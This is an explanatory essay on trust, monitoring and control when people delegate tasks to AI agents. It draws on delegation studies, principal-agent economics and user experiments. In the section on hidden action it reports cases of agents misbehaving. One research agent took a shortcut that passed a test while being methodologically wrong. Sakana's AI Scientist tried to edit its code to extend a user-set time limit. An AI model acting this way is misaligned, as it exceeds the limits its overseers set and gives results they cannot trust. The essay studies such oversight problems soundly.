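# Trust, monitoring and control when people delegate tasks to autonomous systems

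## What does a person hand over when they delegate to an autonomous system?

Delegating to an autonomous system means giving a task to a machine or computer program and leaving it some freedom to decide how to do the task. Pilots delegate flying to an autopilot, and paper mills run on automatic controllers. The newest such systems are AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The delegator is the person who hands over the task and has to live with how the agent does it. Economists also use "agent" for a human worker who acts on someone's behalf.

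Having control over an agent makes people more willing to give it work, but using that control takes up some of the time and attention they saved by delegating.

### From using a tool to delegating

A person who delegates a task hands over discretion as well as execution, meaning the freedom to choose among the ways of doing the task that the instruction leaves open. Someone who uses a tool makes the decisions and the tool carries them out, as when a calculator adds the numbers its user enters. But someone who asks an assistant to set up a meeting with a partner group next week has chosen only the goal, and hasn't specified the day, the length, what to do if someone is away, or whether an existing appointment may move. An instruction that settled all of this could easily take longer to write than the meeting takes to arrange.

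In *Delegating to software agents*, Lewis and Milewski (1997) drew an early contrast between the traditional view of computing, in which people use software tools to perform tasks, and delegation, in which they entrust tasks to an autonomous system, then monitor and evaluate its performance. They thought this change was dramatic because delegation "can be a difficult and often-avoided behavior in humans". They therefore advised designers to consider management science and organisational psychology at least as relevant as the usual research on how people operate machines. If they were right, people could leave a competent agent unused because they dislike handing over work.

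Delegation also passes on authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegating a job from splitting it into parts, because a delegator assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. For example, an assistant who accepts a meeting for someone has committed that person to attend.

Researchers have roughly measured how much discretion people hand over to a programming agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in the transcripts and attribute each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done)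 but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A single instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred.

People who knew the task well handed over more at a time. Sessions that the model rated as expert had about twelve actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. This could be because experts write more precise instructions and so can safely leave the rest open, though the model's ratings were themselves partly based on precision.

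### An agent that handles a research leader's email

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman who leads a research group and delegates her professional correspondence to an AI agent. The agent sorts incoming messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and escalates some items, meaning it stops and refers the decision to her. It handles dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, and confidentiality rules differ among them.

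Two things go wrong in the story, though no single step looks like a mistake. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings for sensible reasons, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. But most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the research leader regards supervising students as one of her main duties. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to people who ask for it and have some reason to see it. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

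A human secretary might well have avoided both. Someone who works in the group learns that students come first, and the leader can ask whether the secretary understands why that matters and judge the answer. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has not learned the group's priorities this way, and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. The leader therefore has to put more of what she cares about into the instructions, and she may not know what she left out until something goes wrong.

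What she has handed over depends on how she oversees the agent. Suppose she reviews every message through an approval prompt, a request to allow a particular action before the agent takes it. At forty items an hour, she gets a prompt every ninety seconds. She has handed over the typing and scheduling but kept nearly all the discretion. Baum and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of having the agent. She would have a good chance of stopping the manuscript, but she might still miss what was happening to the students, because she would see the refusals one at a time and each would look reasonable.

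If she reads a weekly summary instead, the agent has real discretion from Monday to Friday. A summary that sorted refusals by type of correspondent would show her the problem with the students, and she could change the instructions for the following week. But the meetings would still not have happened, and she could not recall the manuscript. A weekly review therefore suits drafts much better than sent emails. Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, and they want tighter limits on authority for irreversible actions.

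She could also do neither. This saves her the most time, but she finds out about a problem only when a student complains or a stranger quotes the manuscript. Baum and colleagues hold that a delegator must still answer for what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Without oversight, the research leader has only her trust in the agent to rely on. Most researchers on organisations start from the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that brought the idea to machines, treats trust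 as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The two definitions are compatible enough to combine for delegation, where trust is the delegator's willingness to be exposed to what the agent does, given what they expect of it.

An agent's trustworthiness is the extent to which it does what the delegator would want, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Hearing about the manuscript changed the research leader's trust in the email agent, but not the agent's trustworthiness.

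Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act or using its work, with or without checks. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a research leader with four hundred unread messages may let an agent handle them while doubting that it will do well.

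Strong controls also allow people to rely on an agent without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues observed that people can cooperate with someone they do not trust if some outside mechanism removes the risk. If nothing leaves the research leader's mailbox without her approval, she risks little by using the agent, so her use of it is little evidence of whether she trusts it. The claim that control "builds trust" can therefore mean either that people come to expect better of the agent or that they are just willing to use it while the controls last.

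Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual trustworthiness on the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this level overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, and both have caused problems. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

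Trust depends on the task in hand, so people can trust an agent with one job and refuse it another. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes letting several AI agents decide which emails deserve attention. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he was comfortable stopping. The same agents also draft replies. He always rejects these, though he doesn't think they are bad, because he wants to know what goes out in his name and what he is agreeing to, and because he finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

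Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter standard from research on automation, under which trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this standard, a delegator's trust in a reliable agent is not calibrated if it comes from the agent's polite writing, and it would persist if the agent became unreliable but stayed polite. The same paper notes that researchers usually vary how good a system is, count how often people follow it, and use that count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although strictly it measures only reliance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that the trust people report can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour, so a questionnaire cannot replace observing what they do.

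### Monitoring, control and autonomy

Oversight covers both monitoring and control. Monitoring means getting information about what the agent is doing or has done. Control is the power to forbid, approve, change, stop or undo those actions. The weekly summary lets the research leader monitor the agent but gives her no control over messages already sent. A fixed block on sending attachments outside the university would give her control without requiring her to monitor anything.

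Autonomy is how much an agent may decide and do without a person's involvement. The person who sets up an agent can choose its autonomy separately from its capability. An out-of-office reply, for example, is very simple software, but it answers everyone without asking. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent with few tools and no supervision as having high autonomy, and one with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback as having low autonomy. People often confuse autonomy with capability, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), even most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of how well agents perform.

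One way to grade autonomy is by what the person still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels of increasing autonomy, in which the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. An operator gives commands for specific tasks, and an observer only monitors. The agent consults an approver only when it has failed, when the risk is high or when an action needs permission, so a research leader who approves every message allows her agent less autonomy than that. With the weekly summary, she is close to being an observer.

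### What present agents add

In the delegation described so far, the delegator chooses the task and the agent chooses how to do it. The personal assistants that companies released in the autumn of 2026 also choose some of the tasks. OpenAI launched its assistants, called dots, in September for subscribers to its Pro plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as taking on "ongoing responsibilities" and finding "ways to help before you ask". In one of the company's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot found the task, judged it worthwhile and worked out the method without being asked, and the user only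 had to decide whether to approve the request.

The range of possible actions is also growing. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites for their users, and that Plus subscribers in the United States can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. On October 21, Anthropic (2026) opened a competing app, Claude Duet, to some subscribers. In it, Claude works as a proactive agent.

Agents already handle some email tasks with little human involvement. In a study of autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, on scales from 1 to 10. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy, among the highest scores, and only 1.7 for risk. The low risk score is believable for any one message. But the study rated actions individually and could not reconstruct how they add up over time, so its figures would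 not have shown a pattern like the one with the declined students.

An agent that sorts mail also has discretion over some of the information its owner could use to judge it, because it decides which messages the owner sees. While Siegler still read his inbox, he could check the agents' selections against it. Now that he has stopped, he may learn that they wrongly passed over a message only when the sender writes again.

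## Why do people want to watch and to be able to step in?

People may want to oversee an agent because they can't otherwise see its work, such as the messages that Siegler's agents pass over. They may also have at least three other reasons. They may have to answer for what the agent did, they may enjoy making decisions themselves whatever the result, or they may care about the task and not want to lose it. A measure that addresses one of these reasons may not address the others. For instance, a complete log would show Siegler what the agents missed, but it wouldn't help someone who enjoys answering letters.

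### The delegator cannot see what the agent does

Someone who hands work to another person usually sees the result but little of how the work was done. Economists call this hidden action. It causes trouble when the worker (the agent) and the delegator (the principal) have different interests, a combination known as the principal-agent problem. The principal can't judge the agent by results alone, because a bad result may come from bad luck and a good one from careless work.

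Adam Smith described a case in 1776. The directors of joint-stock companies managed other people's money, and he did not expect them to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" that partners gave to their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, opened with that passage and then worked out what the problem costs. They defined agency costs as a sum:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

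The principal pays the monitoring costs. Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" to cover control as well as observation, including budgets, operating rules and pay policies. The agent pays the bonding costs, to guarantee that the agent will not do certain harmful things or that the principal will be compensated if the agent does. The residual loss is the money value of the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

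Trying to remove the residual loss altogether can be a mistake. Suppose a human secretary's misjudged refusals cost the research leader $110 a week, and the leader's time is worth $50 an hour. Her first hour of checking prevents $80 of the loss, and a second hour prevents the other $30. Counting her time, she loses $110 if she never checks, $80 if she checks for one hour and $100 if she checks for two. She does best to check for one hour and accept a few bad refusals.

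An AI agent has no wages or career, so bonuses, promotion and the threat of dismissal can't motivate it. It can't pay compensation either, though the company that sells it could offer refunds or build in limits on what the agent can do. That company's interests may also conflict with the user's. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that the provider may have optimised even a competent agent for its own commercial goals. If a shopping agent favoured the provider's business partners, the user would have an ordinary principal-agent problem with the provider.

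An agent can act in ways the delegator would not want even when its provider means well. Jensen and Meckling noted that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including writing their own paper. With an AI agent, a gap between what the delegator asked for and what they wanted is enough to cause these costs.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe such a gap in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead treated one fly's data as if it represented the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the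 permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher described as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer.

This is hidden action without a motive, since the agent gained nothing by skipping the work. The researchers still could not rely on the result until they had checked how the agent had produced it. Setting firm rules in advance does not remove the problem either. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran past the time limit that users could set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

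AI agents ought to be easier to check than people in one respect, because software can record every step an agent takes, whereas a manager cannot follow a secretary around all day. But the record can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. The agents' actions are hidden in this case because the delegator doesn't have time to read the record.

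Human organisations have dealt with a similar problem by dividing decisions into stages and giving them to different people. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that partnerships, financial mutuals and non-profit organisations all separate the people who initiate and carry out decisions from those who ratify and monitor them. An approval prompt lets the delegator ratify the system's decisions. A later section discusses whether delegators would spot a bad decision before ratifying it.

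### The delegator has to answer for the result

People can want control even over an agent they expect to do well, if others will blame them for its mistakes. For example, an employee has to explain a mistaken order to a manager even if the company pays the whole cost. Baum and colleagues' research leader would similarly have to answer for mistakes in her agent's messages.

Passi and Singh object that users often get this responsibility without the means to fulfil it. They quote OpenAI, which told users in its 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT that "you're always in control" because the system asks permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it. In their view, this makes the user the safety mechanism. Such users risk becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish, writing in 2019 about people and robots, called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force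 of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for failures that other people's decisions caused.

Passi and Singh argue that for oversight to be effective, users need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and be able to direct it and step in before a failure gets worse. They found that builders concentrate on letting users step in, and sometimes on letting them direct the system, partly because it's easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of what the agent has done.

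An example from the same laboratory shows why a stop button may not be enough. The task was to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame. Some programming languages number list items from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between the two kinds without adjusting for this, every label ends up one frame off. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, so a researcher who could stop the agent at any moment would have no reason to do so.

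This is good evidence that even specialists find an agent's work hard to check. It is weaker evidence about blame, because the cases come from a team that was testing agents, and nobody in them takes the blame for an agent's failure. Their main proposal is still sensible, which is that organisations that deploy agents should decide who may halt one, withdraw its access or order a rerun, and give those people the time and training to do it.

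Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. As written, the article covers all four of Passi and Singh's components. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not normally cover an agent that sorts a professor's email.

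Being answerable does not always make people want to step in, however. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in distinguishing legal responsibility, moral responsibility and a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others. In a study it reports on what influences drivers to take back control of a self-driving car, the more participants trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. They generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

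The study recorded stated intentions, and driving, unlike office work, involves immediate danger. Still, it suggests that people can accept responsibility without paying attention. Answerability may better explain why an employer puts a person in charge of an agent than what that person then does.

### People pay to decide for themselves

People may insist on making a decision because they believe they would make it better than anyone else, in which case they value control as a means to a good result. To show that people also value control for itself, an experimenter has to separate that value from the value of an expected better outcome. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for doing this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* and found that a large majority of their participants valued the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brought them.

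Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much money people would give up to keep control. Participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also separately estimated how likely each was to succeed. Going by those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but the participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

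Overconfidence cannot easily explain this premium, because the comparison uses participants' own estimates, including any inflated ones. But it does explain some of the behaviour that an observer might attribute to a love of control. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* compared participants with imaginary bettors who had accurate beliefs and wanted only money. Participants were 20% more likely than those bettors to choose control. Overconfidence explained part of the difference, but the wish for control was the only possible explanation for 34% of it.

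The exact size of the premium is somewhat uncertain because it was calculated as the part of participants' choices that their beliefs about the odds did not explain. If participants reported those beliefs inexactly, some of the error could look like a taste for control. The experiment also differed from delegation to AI agents because the partner was a person, and participants who bet on themselves had to answer the question as well as make the choice. Participants could not approve or stop someone else's work, as most people who delegate to AI agents can.

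If the premium does carry over to agents, monitoring has a value beyond the losses it prevents. Jensen and Meckling treat it purely as a cost, which the principal should pay only to prevent those losses. A research leader who likes having the last word gets something from approving messages even in a week when every message was fine, so she could reasonably keep checking for longer than the $80 example would justify. She might also turn down an agent that does the job slightly better than she does. The next section covers whether a right to approve or change the agent's work would win her over.

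### Some people want to keep the task

An approval prompt is little use to someone who wants to do the work. An illustrator who approves finished pictures still hasn't drawn anything.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, found signs of this attachment across many jobs. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much they would want an AI system to do particular tasks from their own work if it could do them completely. The average answer was on the favourable side of the scale for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in the arts, design and media. One worker in that group welcomed AI for research but added, "I create my design by myself".

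Across all the tasks, workers wanted automation less when they enjoyed the task (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none) and when they worried about losing their job (−0.22). Both relationships are fairly weak. They also call for different responses, because a worker who fears for their job might be content to supervise the agent if the employer kept paying for supervision, while a worker who enjoys the task would lose the work they enjoy.

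Wheeler and colleagues found a similar pattern outside paid work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults on 45 everyday uses of AI agents, from packing lists to coping with stress. Each person rated nine of these, one from each area of life. After allowing for differences in trust, prior use, expected savings and other factors, the researchers found that people who worried more that automation would make their life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. The effect was small. Each extra point of worry, on a five-point scale, went with a fall of 0.08 points in the amount of automation people wanted, also on a five-point scale, while each extra point of trust in the agent went with a rise of 0.47. Trust was therefore a much stronger predictor across everyday tasks, though attachment to a task may matter more for some people, such as keen cooks or diarists.

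### Which actions make people want to approve first

People who want control rarely want the same amount over everything an agent does. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had all used ChatGPT but had little experience of agents that act for them. After each task, they rated how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

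| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file is the final version to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, and their wish to approve it was by far the strongest, significantly higher than for every other task. But they did not think it needed much more supervision. Their ratings for the supervision required ranged from 2.05 to 2.60, and the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. They seem to have wanted the agent to stop once, just before sending, and to have been fairly relaxed about the rest.

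Pochampally and colleagues call what the students felt "delegation regret", which people feel when an agent has competently done something they would not have authorised. It differs from disappointment at bad work and from what aviation researchers call automation surprise, in which pilots cannot understand what the cockpit system has just done. The students knew that the agent had sent the email, and most thought the text was adequate or good. But all 20 commented that it had gone out without anyone asking them, and 18 said they had wanted a preview.

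The task told participants to have the agent draft and send the email, so in one sense they had authorised it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student had approved sending an email, but not this particular one. People give instructions before they know exactly what they will get, and the preview is their first chance to object to the details.

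Students also felt regret when nothing had left the computer. In the scheduling task, eight were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder without telling them. The schedule was useful and the file was harmless. A short notice would probably have satisfied them, whereas the agent needed to give people a chance to say no to the email.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They base this on comparing the email, which they classed as moderate in stakes, with the check on the final version of an assignment, which they classed as high. But they classed both tasks as irreversible, even though in the second the agent only told the student which file to submit. The low demand for approval in that task shows that students are comfortable taking advice on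 an important matter when they can check it before acting. They might feel differently about an agent that submitted the assignment for them. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

The size of the reaction is uncertain too. Every student did the tasks in the same order. Their version of the agent sends emails without showing them first, so the ratings partly reflect dislike of that design. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, which may have lowered trust. The researchers didn't ask directly about regret, but inferred it from the ratings and written comments. They did ask for the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, so it's not so surprising that all 20 students named the one step they couldn't undo. However, the students knew that the email was going to a test account, and they might have minded more if it had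 gone to a real professor.

The study of twenty students at one university shows that people can be satisfied with an agent's work and still object to its having acted, but not how common this reaction is among other people or whether it fades as users get used to the agent. The reaction fits the reasons people want control. An email to a professor goes out in the student's name, so the student has to answer for it, and checking a log afterwards can't correct it. Siegler rejects his agents' drafts partly for the same reason.

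### What larger surveys found

People may be glad to have an agent write an email and still want to send it themselves, which could reconcile Wheeler and colleagues' results with the students'. In the survey, communication was one of the areas in which people most wanted automation, just behind travel, and 25.3% of the answers there asked for the agent to do the entire task, the highest share in any area. But the email scenario was about drafting messages and didn't mention sending them. The other communication scenarios were translation, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service.

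The survey offers some evidence that stakes matter less than one might expect. After controlling for trust and other factors, the researchers found that people did not want significantly less automation of tasks that affected their own long-term well-being or that of people they cared about. But high stakes may still make people want less automation by lowering their trust in the agent, and a model that holds trust constant would miss that effect.

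Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how they would like the AI system to perform the task. Many described what the researchers call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does most of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". Yet only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly asked to keep final authority, such as review or approval, while 48.0% asked the agent to carry out the task or act for them.

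That 8.8% is far below the near-unanimous demand among the students, at least partly because the two groups were asked differently. People answering an open question mention only what comes to mind, and someone imagining a helpful agent may not think of it sending the wrong thing. The students had just watched that happen when they rated whether the agent should have asked. So 8.8% probably underestimates how many people want approval rights over consequential actions, and the students' ratings probably overstate the demand in everyday use.

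For their best-known result, Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration with an AI system each task would need, from none to essential, and asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks on the same scale. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of the tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on the remaining quarter. The researchers read this as a general preference among workers for more human agency. But the question was about how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively", so a worker who thinks that AI makes a lot of mistakes would give a high answer even without wanting to be in charge.

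The interviews that accompanied the survey gave similar results. Among workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI, the most common concerns were distrust of its accuracy, capability or reliability (45.0%) and fear of losing their job (23.0%). One worker wanted an assistant to do research but said, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy". Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, and further improvement should weaken the desire to check their work for errors, but not necessarily the desire to have the final say for its own sake.

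The control that people asked for in these studies required little effort from them. The survey participants rated imaginary agents, and most of Wheeler and colleagues' sample already used AI often and described themselves as knowledgeable about it. The students each dealt with a single email, which they could have approved in a few seconds. The research leader's agent handles forty items an hour, and a student who would insist on seeing one email to a professor might feel differently after reviewing thirty.

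## Does having control make people more willing to delegate?

People are more willing to use an imperfect system when they can change its output, even slightly. The best evidence comes from forecasting experiments, and the evidence is weaker for agents that take actions. Control can also make people more willing to delegate without improving their judgement of the agent or the quality of the work.

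### A small right to adjust a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would put up with a forecasting model's mistakes if they could correct some of them. Their earlier work had found that most people would rely on a model if they knew nothing about its record, but tended to prefer human forecasts once they had seen it make mistakes, even if they had watched the model beat the human.

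In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test. They had the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. Everyone learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a bigger bonus. Three of the four groups had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. Of the people who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 73% of those who could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts and 76% of those who could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

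The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could not adjust them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively. The 2-percentile limit gave people very little control, since even using it perfectly would cut the model's average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5. People who chose the model under this limit moved its forecasts by an average of just 1.3 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the result but cared little about having more.

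Having some control also made people more willing to rely on another person's forecasts. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some people the model's forecasts and others an earlier participant's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

In the first two experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who could not, because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than they were. The adjustments themselves often made the forecasts worse. In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts and chose their method for the second. Those who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, those who adjusted the model freely by 20.3, those who accepted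 it unchanged by 18.2, and those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. The last two figures are too close to show which method was better. Because people chose their own methods, the groups may also have differed in other ways. But in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random, free adjustment also produced significantly larger errors than accepting the model unchanged.

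In the third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with their method after using it than those who had not, but they were not significantly more confident that it had performed well. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of the people who had been forced to accept its forecasts. Having control may therefore have made people more willing to give it up. However, the people forced to accept the model's forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they had had no chance to find out how hard the task was.

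### Why a forecast is easier to hand over than a chain of actions

A forecast has no effect until someone accepts it. The participants could see each forecast, adjust it if they disagreed and go on to the next student, whose forecast did not depend on the last one. An agent's actions often do depend on each other. If the email agent accepts a meeting on Tuesday, it may then decline a student who wanted the same hour. To fix this, the research leader has to cancel the meeting and apologise to two people. Some actions can't be corrected at all, which is why the students who felt delegation regret wanted to see the email before it went out.

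It's also hard to say what counts as a small adjustment to an action. The research leader could be allowed to reword her agent's emails but not to change who receives them. Her control would be limited, like the two-percentile adjustment, but it would not have stopped the manuscript from circulating.

Limits on adjustment helped the forecasters partly because they knew nothing the model didn't. The research leader knows that students come first, which her agent doesn't know, so her corrections are more likely to be improvements. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can increase accuracy when forecasters have important information the model lacks. In that case, tightly limiting people's control could do harm, even if the control they kept were enough to persuade them to use the agent.

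### Household agents that switch electricity tariffs

In *Tariff Agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015) tested an agent that chose electricity tariffs for people in their homes. Participants fitted a sensor that measured their actual electricity use. Each day, the agent predicted the next day's use, calculated its cost on several tariffs, and picked the cheapest. The tariffs were invented and the participants' real bills did not change, but each participant had a budget that shrank with the daily cost, and received whatever was left as a shopping voucher. The agent assumed that each day's use would match the previous day's, so it was sometimes wrong.

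Users could set the agent's autonomy to one of three levels and change it whenever they liked. At the lowest level, which was the default, the agent texted a suggestion to switch tariffs and waited for the user to reply "Yes". At the middle level, it switched the tariff and texted the user to say so. At the highest level, it switched without sending a text. Five of the ten participants in the first, two-week trial moved to the middle level, as did four of the 12 in a six-week trial. Nobody in either trial chose the highest level.

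The middle and highest levels gave users nearly the same control. At both, the agent switched without asking, and users could take the decision back by changing a setting on the website. The middle level added only a text message, and in the first trial users would have received a daily report naming the previous day's tariff anyway. So people who had already let the agent decide still wanted to know straight away what it had decided. One of them, Louisa, was too busy to want another task, but she liked the text message because it kept her informed and made her "feel in control". She mostly left the switching to the agent, yet she described the benefit as "I can change the tariff".

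Users could also tell the agent how much electricity they expected to use the next day, for instance if they planned to do the laundry. In the longer trial, 11 of the 12 did so at least once. They did it 110 times and ended up on the cheapest tariff in 85 of those cases (77%), while the agent's own predictions of the cheapest tariff were right 65% of the time on average. The comparison is rough, because people may have stepped in on days that were unusually easy or hard to predict, but it fits the idea that control is more useful to people who know something the agent doesn't. But Stewart, who had moved to the middle level, expected to make about as many mistakes as the agent and stopped logging in every day.

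Every participant in these trials had adjustable autonomy, so the trials don't show that it caused people to delegate. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. Most people in the longer trial also stayed on the default level, perhaps from inertia. They could also have asked for less frequent reports, but none did.

More worryingly, Alan and colleagues found that when users could adjust the agent's autonomy, they took responsibility for bad outcomes and spoke tolerantly of its mistakes. One user, Peter, said, "ultimately you have to be responsible for it". This tolerance may keep people using a helpful agent after an occasional error. But if users blame themselves for an agent's mistakes, they may also be slow to notice that it makes too many. *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching* (2014), an earlier paper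 on the two-week trial, reported that users found the agent generally trustworthy even though it had saved them very little.

Willingness to delegate is therefore a poor measure of success by itself. *Helping Users Adopt and Delegate Agency to Autonomous Agents in Everyday Life* (Verame, 2018) reviewed studies of agents for ordinary users, including the tariff trials. In these studies, some people used an agent too little because they worried about losing money, while others relied on it too much because they knew little about how it worked. Control that encouraged both groups to delegate more would help the first and harm the second.

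### Taking part in an AI agent's work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the effects of control on trust, calibration and results. In it, 248 people carried out six everyday tasks with an AI agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither. For three of the tasks, the researchers chose cases where the agent's first plan was flawed.

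Taking part made no significant difference to how much people trusted the agent, as measured by a questionnaire at the end. Their trust in the agent was far more closely related to their general tendency to trust such systems, with a correlation of 0.70.

The researchers had expected people who worked on a plan to become more critical of it, as programmers do when they look for errors in code. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. About 50% of answers were calibrated in all four groups. Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would have scored about the same, and most participants came close to trusting every plan. On the three tasks with good original plans, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated, depending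 on the task and group, compared with 3% to 27% on the other three.

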